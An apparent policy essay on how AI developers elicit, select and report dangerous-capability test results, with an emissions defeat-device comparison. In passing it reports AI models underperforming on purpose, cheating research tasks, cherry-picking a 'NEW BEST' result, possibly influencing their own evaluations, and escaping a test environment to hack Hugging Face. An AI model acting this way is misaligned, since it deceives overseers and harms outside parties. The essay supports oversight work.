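Further training can also fail to bring out a model's best performance. Redwood Research notes that models may do worse when they imitate people than when they use their own methods. In METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them on human solutions might teach them a less effective strategy. Redwood Research argues these points but does not measure how much further training adds. The evidence for the effect of scaffolds and token budgets is much stronger.

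### When have testers done enough?

METR tried to answer this question in its 2024 guidelines. They asked testers to give the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, then sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. Refusals, software bugs and answers submitted without checking were "spurious" failures, which testers had to correct or count as successes. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, had no obvious fix. Testers had to make a serious effort to reduce these on a set of practice tasks, but could leave any that appeared in the final test. A third category covered fixes that would help with some tasks but cause problems with others.

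The guidelines also addressed the temptation to lower a score. Testers could exclude or repeat runs that had gone wrong, but if this significantly reduced the total score, METR would treat it as evidence of gaming. At the end, testers had to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and METR suggested that another team then try to improve it. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

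Even a truthful declaration of this kind covers only the methods the testers know, so a failed test can't prove that the model lacks the ability. A model might also underperform deliberately.

Testers can also miss a capability by chance if they make too few attempts. If a model fails a task 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if the true rate were only 1%, someone who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

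Testers can look for a plateau, the point where extra effort stops improving the score. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis, and treats a score that is still rising at the end of a test as a lower bound. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau may come from a time limit or poor handling of long conversations rather than from the model. METR's researchers expected RE-Bench scores to level off as they allowed more attempts, and saw a hint of this between 12 and 20 attempts. The scores kept rising when they collected more data, joelbkr recalls.

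Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose requiring developers to state and defend the assumption that their elicitation was adequate, with outside experts reviewing the argument. They consider the assumption easier to justify for misuse by criminals. For models that cause harm on their own, they see no current way to justify it, because testers would have to get close to the true limit of the model's ability.

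### How large should a safety margin be?

Since testers can't prove an upper limit on a model's abilities, they can set an alert below the threshold, as Google DeepMind does, and respond when the score reaches it. The gap between the alert and the threshold is a safety margin for abilities the tests missed.

Suppose costly obligations apply to models with a hacking time horizon of 10 hours, and a developer tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. On AISI's estimates, raising the limit to 50 million tokens would multiply the horizon of the most advanced models by about seven. The developer should therefore set its alert at about 1.4 hours, a seventh of the threshold. A model that scored 2 hours would look far below the threshold, but it would trigger the alert, and the developer would have to test it more thoroughly.

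The right multiple is hard to know. AISI found that newer models generally gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a margin based on last year's models may be too small for this year's. The right margin also depends on the test. Covering the rise from 5% to 30% in AISI's illustration would take a margin of 25 percentage points, but less than one point would cover the average gain that McFadyen and colleagues found on SWE-Bench Pro. This variation supports Anthropic's decision to abandon its fixed sixfold buffer, but it also gives developers a reason to measure the gap for each new model.

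Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as elicitation methods improve, which would reduce the need to guess how much later methods will add to the score. This works only while the model remains on the developer's servers. If someone steals a copy or the developer publishes the model, a later test may reveal the danger, but the developer can't withdraw the model.

### Can testers try too hard?

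A developer might reply that thorough elicitation exaggerates the risk. If its staff can get a dangerous result only by using a version without refusals, training the model further and drawing on years of experience with it, an ordinary criminal with a paid account probably can't reproduce that result. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors testing a model as stand-ins for lone terrorists. The team would probably be larger and more skilled than the terrorists, so its failure would be reassuring, but its success might be only weak evidence of what a terrorist could do.

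This is a good argument for matching testing effort to the threat. AISI considers different attackers' skill, subject knowledge and computing budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets to show what both poorly funded and well-funded attackers could do. But a developer that chooses which attackers to assume can also choose how hard to test, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that one company gives little detail about the resources it assumes attackers have.

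The objection is much weaker for token budgets and repeated attempts, which attackers can buy. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a model completes an attack on 5% of its runs and each run costs $10, a success costs $200 on average. Few serious criminals would find that price prohibitive, though a score of 5% may look reassuringly low in a system card.

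## What can a developer choose about the model version, the tasks and the report?

Even a developer that works hard at elicitation must choose which model version to test, which tasks to set and which results to publish. Many of these choices have more than one defensible answer, and the one it picks can determine whether the model crosses a threshold.

### The version of the model

Checkpoints from one training run can have different strengths. Anthropic found that some checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. It considered every checkpoint's scores, and many of its published results on dangerous capabilities come from whichever checkpoint scored highest. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, adds that Anthropic's researchers investigated large drops in score between earlier and later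 checkpoints, in case the model was underperforming on purpose, and found nothing alarming.

Another developer might test only the version it plans to release. Suppose the threshold is 50, an earlier checkpoint scored 55 in biology and the final version scores 47. Anthropic's rule would count the 55, while the other developer would report 47. That developer could reasonably argue that customers will never use the earlier checkpoint. But later training may have suppressed the ability without removing it, and someone might restore it with further training.

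Outside testers often have to work with an early version. AISI had three working days to test an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, which thezvi considers only enough time for limited automated tests. If training continues after the testers finish, their results may understate what the released model can do.

Developers also build models that they never release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was keeping one such model for internal use, although it appeared more powerful than the company's best public model. A safety framework that applied only to planned releases would not cover such a model, even though staff might use it to write code, run experiments and build its successors. Anthropic did cover Model 2 in its August 2026 Risk Report, and initially limited its use to parts of the company with better controls.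 But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's review before internal use is much shorter than its main review and relies mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints.

Some outside scrutiny of internal models has begun. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about the AI they use internally. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments like this.

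No developer will repeat every test after each small update, but an exemption for minor updates, like OpenAI's, could let gains build up unnoticed. Suppose the last fully tested version scored 44 against a threshold of 50. Four updates that each add two points would take the model to 52, although none looks significant alone. A developer can avoid this by comparing each update with the last fully tested version, not with the previous update.

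Anthropic ran evaluations on Claude Opus 4.8, an update released in May 2026, and concluded that it did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. Such a comparison is only as reliable as the assessment of the stronger model. In Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the finding on automated research covered all the company's models but was based on the limited abilities of Opus 4.6, so a mistake about that model could have affected the conclusion for the others.

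### Choosing the lowest of several honest results

A developer that tests several checkpoints, with different sets of tasks and different scoring rules, ends up with several honest results. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the model's true score is 55. Each result varies randomly around 55 with a standard deviation of 5, and the results are independent of one another. The developer could report the lowest result or the average:

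| Number of results | Chance that the lowest is below 50 | Chance that the average is below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 1% |
| 10 | 82% | less than 0.1% |

With ten results to choose from, the developer can usually find one that places the model below the threshold, even though the model is above it. None of the results is falsified, and a reader who sees only the lowest can't tell that nine others exist. In practice the results would share many tasks, which would reduce the bias.

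Reporting the highest result causes the opposite error. A model with a true score of 45 would have a 58% chance of crossing the threshold on at least one of five results. Averaging avoids both errors if the differences between results are random. But if one checkpoint is more capable than the others, an average hides this, and the highest score is the better guide. A developer that wants to convince outsiders can commit to one of these rules before it sees any results.

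This kind of selection has already distorted a public ranking where companies wanted high scores. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several variants privately and submit only the score of the one they liked best. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. The Arena's statistical method estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, and assumes that nobody has selected which results to include.

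In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual ranking scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes instead of half. The researchers also entered several private variants in the real Arena and again found large gains from a limited number of variants. Submitting several could give a company an advantage even when the underlying models were identical. The Arena hosted all of these variants, but when a developer tests checkpoints on its own computers, outsiders don't know how many results it had to choose from.

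AI models can select results this way too. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes a session in which the model had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code. It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a "NEW BEST", although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. This matters for capability tests because models now help to run them. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for evaluating Opus 4.6 under time pressure, and acknowledged that a model with bad aims could influence the tests meant to measure it.

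Checks for errors can also push scores in one direction. Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on Anthropic's research tasks, so staff manually checked every run that produced a top score. This makes sense when the developer reports the maximum, but on its own it would miss problems that make a model look less capable, such as refusals and faulty tools. Anthropic also checked all the transcripts automatically for these. It found a bug that had limited Opus 4.6 to a fifth of the text it could handle at once, reran the tests and reported that its earlier decisions still stood.

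### Which tasks count

Developers first decide which abilities have a threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its policy had no threshold for hacking. The model had mastered all of the company's hacking tests, and Anthropic saw signs of abilities it had expected only later. Anthropic added new safeguards, but its policy would not have required them whatever the model scored on those tests. At OpenAI, the same results would have counted towards a formal threshold.

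A developer also has to decide what to do when a test becomes so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models. Anthropic built one test suite from scaled-down versions of its own research projects. A score below 0.6 would show that a model could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher score meant the model needed closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated research tests no longer provided useful evidence, and relied mainly on a staff survey.

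The argument for this is sound, since a model that can't do short research tasks can't replace a researcher, but one that can do them may still be unable to manage a long project. However, these tests could then only relieve Anthropic of obligations, never impose them, and once the model passed, the decision depended on weaker evidence.

A developer can also change the threshold. In Anthropic's trial of virus protocols, graders counted critical failures, up to 18 in each protocol. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign, but for Opus 4.6 it lowered the threshold to 1.8. The group using the model averaged 6.6 failures, so the change did not affect the result. However, a future model whose users averaged three failures would no longer trigger the warning.

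Anthropic explained that it had consulted experts and that the new threshold better reflected the difficulties people would face in a laboratory. A protocol with three critical failures may well be useless. But Anthropic would also have to take on the obligations if a model crossed the threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it made the change for scientific reasons or for convenience. A developer can make such a change more credible by announcing it before testing the next model.

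A developer that sets a threshold in advance can still choose what it requires. In another biology trial, Anthropic registered two conditions beforehand. Model users had to do significantly better than people with only the internet, and at least some model users had to succeed fully. The model users scored about twice as high, but experts did not broadly judge any single plan as highly creative or likely to succeed. The model might have crossed the threshold if Anthropic had set only the first condition.

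By August 2026 Anthropic had a new test for automated research, called CoBench. According to thezvi, it measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%.

Leaving out easy problems keeps a test useful for longer, but it changes what a score means. Suppose the test originally had 100 problems and Anthropic removed 40 that Mythos Preview could already solve. If Model 2 could also solve those 40, a score of 62.8% on the other 60 would mean it could solve about 78% of the original set. The 85% mark may be right for the harder test, but the developer chooses both the problems and the mark.

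The choice of measure also affects how big an advance looks. Model 2 scored eight percentage points higher than Mythos Preview on CoBench. But on Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, it was only 1.5 points ahead of the company's best released model, or about a month of progress by thezvi's estimate. Anthropic published both figures, but a developer that wanted the model to look like a minor update could have published only the index.

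### When 16 members of staff decide

Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 is the best-documented example of how these choices can favour a finding that a model is below a threshold. At the time, a model crossed the threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better scaffolds and tools. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, and judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low.

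METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey in detail. METR received the questions, which Anthropic had not published, and summaries of later conversations with some of the staff.

The most serious weakness was that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 30% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people give any percentage. thezvi similarly objected that ruling out an ability takes more than thinking it unlikely.

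The result was also not unanimous at first. Eleven people said that a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with further improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the other five, several of whom had given answers elsewhere that seemed inconsistent with this one. Anthropic said they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. But METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was therefore that 15 people put the chance of a replacement below 50% and one gave no clear answer.

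It was reasonable for Anthropic to ask people to explain inconsistent answers, but it followed up only with those whose answers implied a higher risk. It didn't check whether any of the other 11 had imagined a harder threshold than the real one. METR also thought that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, though it had seen only summaries. thezvi was more suspicious, and wondered whether the follow-ups had reminded people how important it was not to say yes.

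METR also found smaller problems in the survey's wording. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" the threshold, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Either could have led people to give lower estimates. The question also specified "modest" improvements to scaffolds, but Anthropic left out the word "modest" in the Risk Report. Someone who doubted that modest improvements would be enough might have thought that major ones would be.

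Anthropic also chose which staff to survey. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, but this one deliberately included people from a wider range of roles. The median estimate was that the model raised productivity by 100%, and Anthropic noted that the estimates were lower than in the earlier surveys. It acknowledged that both approaches have drawbacks, since heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while light users may not know what the model can do. Some of the staff's experience was with earlier checkpoints of the model. METR recommended a larger sample and more detail about how long people had used the model and what access they had.

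Even a perfect survey would have answered only part of the question. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people decided what to study. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely but wanted an explicit argument for it.

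METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Based on the original Risk Report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because it had measured the model's abilities in its own tests, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this evidence helpful but not sufficient.

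The conclusion was probably right, but some of METR's best evidence for it came from months of public use after the model's release. Anthropic had to rely on the survey when it decided to release the model. If the model had been able to automate dangerous research, the same survey might well have failed to show it.

Anthropic also had little to gain from understating this score. Crossing the threshold would have required a particular level of security, which the company already had, and a written argument that the model's own aims did not pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic prepared this argument anyway because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. The example shows how individually defensible choices can produce a weak argument that a model is below a threshold, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic was trying to avoid the obligations.

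METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR (2026) published its findings in May.

For the next model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolds. This time Anthropic held no follow-up conversations, although it suspected these would have lowered the numbers. The five people who gave these answers are almost the same share as the five of 16 who first gave a higher-risk answer about Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. With such small samples, the survey may not detect even a large improvement.

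Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The company described this as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer and admitted that the basis for it was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others. By then the threshold had also changed to refer to the company's entire research staff or to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

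### What the developer publishes

Readers of a system card need to know both the scores and why the developer thinks they are low enough. Critics complained in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly left out the explanation. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests that the company reported. OpenAI said that its models were close to the High threshold but did not say what result would have put them over it. Google DeepMind published scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests about dangerous materials, without saying how people had done on them. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, for which it had already adopted stricter safeguards, but a weaker model could still be dangerous.

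The critics also found signs that the companies had tested their models poorly. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of METR's AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the model's predecessor. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 when it allowed several attempts. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The critics thought Meta's tests had failed to show that its model was safe, though they did not think the model was dangerous.

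Google DeepMind's revised score was an improvement, and Anthropic's later reports answer some of the other objections. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic gives the purpose and pass mark of most of its tests and says which ones no longer affect the decision. For Mythos Preview, it also published examples of the model's failures to explain why it did not think the model could replace researchers. thezvi, who was initially sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports, found that the August edition disclosed many new facts, some of them alarming, that the company could have withheld. These changes make weak arguments easier to spot, but they don't make the tests stronger.

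Developers still leave out some results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week testing whether Opus 4.6 could help biology experts in a national security context. Anthropic's system card describes this work but not what the testers found. There may be good security reasons to keep such results secret, but readers then have to trust that the results were consistent with the rule-out.

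A developer can also choose when to publish its report. Anthropic published the separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work on 10 February 2026, several days after the model's release. METR did not begin its official review of the section on automated research until March, so even a very critical review could not have delayed the launch.

Free Systems' website *Model Cards* compares the published documents for 28 models from nine developers to help readers find gaps in what the developers report. A gap could mean that the developer never ran a test, ran it and judged the result uninformative, or ran it and disliked the result. Developers could remove much of this doubt by listing every dangerous-capability test they ran on each model, including those whose results they keep secret.

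## Have frontier developers declared crossings when it cost them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both classified models as above their own capability thresholds and taken on extra obligations as a result. In most cases they did this as a precaution, because they couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

| Date | Model | Declaration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons | Precaution |
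| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Definite finding |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | Definite finding |

### The precautionary declarations

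Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections its policy required for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. The company added filters to block help with these weapons and tightened its security against theft of the model.

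In June 2025, OpenAI described how it would strengthen its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold in biology. The next month it rated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, High in biology without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same approach in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. By July 2026 these ratings had become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both areas, including the smallest and cheapest.

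The biology rating for GPT-6 Astra shows how much discretion a developer has in such cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be useful. One of the three was a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. The model answered 63% correctly and exceeded the threshold only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI also noted that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion, so a developer that wanted to rule out a crossing could have waited for those studies.

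In 2025, Google DeepMind reported only early warnings. It said Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert point for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical capability level, and the company sped up its work on safeguards. It later said Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert point for chemical and biological weapons. These alerts do not show whether the company would declare a full crossing.

Anthropic reached different conclusions in its latest decisions on two biology thresholds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treats that model as reaching the threshold for known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, was still below the threshold for new weapons.

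### Could OpenAI have denied that Astra was Critical?

The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a developer will declare a crossing even when that brings burdensome obligations, because OpenAI had plausible grounds for a lower rating. Its staff had the model attack a widely used browser without suggestions from their experts. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public one. OpenAI could have stopped there and recorded that the model had not broken into a hardened target. Instead, its staff had the model adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, the model went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

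Irregular, the outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since OpenAI's definition requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, OpenAI could have cited these findings and kept the model at High.

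### What the Astra declaration cost

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI had not published a release date, so it is unclear how much of that time was delay. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the government it planned to delay the release.

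OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety. Astra's rating probably did not cause the pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August, before OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might be Critical. In September OpenAI wrote that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident in July, when other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In August, however, it had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

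Other burdens are easier to trace to Astra. From 7 August OpenAI monitored all use of the model with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests. It also applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra, and 11 days later a significant number of tasks were still on hold because they did not meet those rules. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing a task needs, which would mean that a fixed amount of computing does about a sixth less work. The company extended this monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

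OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. The hack and Astra's abilities had both prompted these requirements, so the cost of the delay cannot be attributed to either alone. OpenAI has not published a total cost. Forlini reports an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million in computing, but this covers the investigation of the hack.

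Restricting access to Astra may have hurt OpenAI less than it appears. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the general version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks of this kind under the general safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. This severely restricts security researchers outside the programme. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, completed 5% of these tasks under the general safeguards, so most of the restriction was in place before the Critical rating.

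A limited first release does not necessarily result from a crossing either. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, and says it did so at the US government's request. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that paying ChatGPT customers would get access to Astra within days of the first organisations.

The November declaration seems to have been much less of a burden for OpenAI. In September, the company had rated GPT-6 Astra below High in AI self-improvement, when the model scored 78% on a test of finding errors in OpenAI's own research experiments. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and launched the model the day it published the rating. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) links to a report that developers would pay less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for its predecessor.

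GPT-6.2 Astra was also Critical in cybersecurity, so OpenAI already had to apply strict security and monitoring. A second rating probably added few obligations, which makes this declaration, though honest, a weaker test of honesty than the one in September. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging", but doubted that its extra monitoring and checks would be enough if they were really needed.

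### Why else might a developer declare a crossing?

These declarations show that developers do not always keep their models below the threshold. They are weaker evidence that developers would declare a crossing however burdensome the obligations, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have had other reasons to declare.

A developer that declares a crossing as a precaution doesn't have to rely on weak tests to argue that its model is below the threshold. This is attractive when the safeguards are ready, because the developer has already done most of what the declaration requires. Anthropic's written argument for Opus 4.6 was a similar precaution. Declaring is less attractive when a crossing would force a company to stop development for a year. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause suggests that a developer facing a very burdensome obligation may change the rule before it applies to any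 model.

Another possibility is that Astra's results were too strong to deny. ExploitBench, the hacking test on which Astra scored 100%, is public, and Irregular had seen the model break into browsers, phones and cloud databases. OpenAI also had to tell the makers of the affected software about the flaws. If OpenAI had called the model harmless, outsiders would soon have discovered that the claim was false. This makes a rating below High implausible, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose Critical when it had an argument for High.

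The ability also had commercial value. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the model's cybersecurity skills and its ExploitBench score. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. A company that wants customers to believe its AI is this capable has less reason to hide a dangerous ability. But OpenAI could have advertised the score without the Critical label and the obligations that came with it. Commercial value explains the biology ratings even less well, because few customers want help with pathogens.

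Political pressure may have mattered too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, describes a wave of security incidents at AI companies and efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The Trump administration was also working out how to evaluate models before release. A company that slowed down voluntarily at that time might have hoped to avoid stricter rules.

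Developers sometimes accept similar costs when no threshold requires it, since the risk of a public disaster can be reason enough to restrict a model. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, yet in June 2026 the company released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable hacking model, and told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative".

None of these explanations rules out honesty, and several could be true at once. They all apply best when outsiders can easily see an ability. A developer would find it easier to understate a model's help with biological weapons, or the work of a model it uses only internally.

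### Crossings that nobody declared

A list of declared crossings leaves out any that a developer missed, and the Hugging Face incident is a reason to ask whether there were some. In that incident, models broke into the systems of five outside organisations. None of them had been designated Critical, since Astra was the first OpenAI model to get that designation and it was not involved. The incident shows that models can cause serious harm before a developer declares them Critical, though it doesn't prove that these models met the definition, which requires hardened targets.

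A developer can also declare a crossing late. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after reaching its preliminary conclusion, based on tests from the previous few days. The announcement was quick, but outsiders can't tell whether an earlier checkpoint would have given the same result if OpenAI had tested it as thoroughly. They also can't count the models for which a developer stopped testing early and never had anything to declare.

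### Why a bunching test cannot settle the matter yet

If developers often understated their scores, there should be an excess of models just below the thresholds, like the excess of Pakistani taxpayers just below the income cutoffs. There are too few models to check this. Suppose that 10% of models would naturally score in a narrow band below a threshold. Researchers would then expect to find three of 30 models in the band. Finding six would be weak evidence of understatement, because chance alone produces six or more about 7% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling, they would need at least 70 models, and more if they also had to estimate the 10% from the data. They would need still more because models from the same company share methods and training data.

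Most thresholds also have no numerical scale. Researchers can say that a taxpayer earned 1,000 rupees less than a cutoff, but they can't say how far a model is from being able to attack "many" hardened systems.

Some of the tests behind these judgments are scored numerically, but developers keep replacing them. For Astra, OpenAI retired the cybersecurity tests it had used to assess the High level because models had mastered them. It also retired two of its three tests for Critical ability in biology and added three new ones. OpenAI wrote that thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set. It based the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to change them. These are good reasons to change a test, but the changes leave researchers with only one or two models measured on the same scale.

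A small cluster of scores below a threshold can be misleading. One of the biology tests that OpenAI kept asks a model to predict how well altered viruses will assemble. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 and Astra 0.528, both below the indicative threshold of 0.600. Bunching could produce two such similar scores, but so could a newer model that is no better at the task.

Researchers could test properly for bunching only if developers used the same numerical tests for several years, with thresholds fixed in advance. Developers would also have to report the score, number of attempts and token budget for every checkpoint they tested, including checkpoints of internal models. This would provide hundreds of scores instead of dozens, though researchers would have to account for the similarity between checkpoints of the same model.

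An outside team could get an answer sooner by retesting the same models. If developers understated their scores by 5 points on average, and the gap between their scores and the outside team's had a standard deviation of 5 points, the team would have about an 80% chance of detecting the understatement with only ten models. The gap might instead mean that the outside team was better at elicitation, so it should also repeat some tests that carry no obligations. Better elicitation would be a poor explanation if the developers' scores were too low only on the tests that could cost them money.

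Researchers could also look for a change like Pakistan's 2008 reform, which ended the bunching by removing the jumps in tax. If a developer greatly reduced the obligations attached to crossing a threshold but kept the same test, and its models' scores then rose faster on that test than on others, this would suggest that the old obligations had been holding down the reported scores.

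## How did carmakers pass emissions tests with polluting cars, and what stopped them?

A manufacturer can't sell a new car model until the model has passed an emissions test. As with a capability threshold, a bad result is expensive for the company, and the company controls much of what the test measures. But the car industry has decades of records that AI lacks, in which independent researchers compared the official figures with the emissions and fuel use they measured on the road.

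### Why a fixed test is easy to recognise

The official test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The car follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. The main American pattern lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that regulators standardise and publish these conditions so that an independent laboratory can repeat the test fairly. Publishing them also lets a manufacturer tune a car for those 31 minutes, or program it to behave differently during them.

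Manufacturers are tempted to cheat on emissions tests because cleaner exhaust makes a car worse in other ways. Diesel engines produce soot and harmful gases called nitrogen oxides (NOx). Feeding some exhaust back into the engine reduces NOx but creates more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the rules required 120,000.

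A defeat device makes a car behave differently in an emissions test than on the road. One part of it checks for signs that no test is under way, and another part weakens the emission controls when those signs appear. If the device misclassifies a test as ordinary driving, the car fails, whereas the opposite error only makes the car run cleanly for a while, at little loss to the manufacturer. The devices that Contag and colleagues studied therefore ran the car as if it were being tested until something ruled out a test.

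Telling a test from ordinary driving doesn't take sophisticated software. In the early 1990s regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off, so General Motors could assume that a Cadillac with its air conditioning on was not being tested. With the air conditioning on, the engine burned a richer fuel mixture, which cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

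### How a test of three cars exposed Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from European-style diesels on American roads. The university's team proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options. The final award was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

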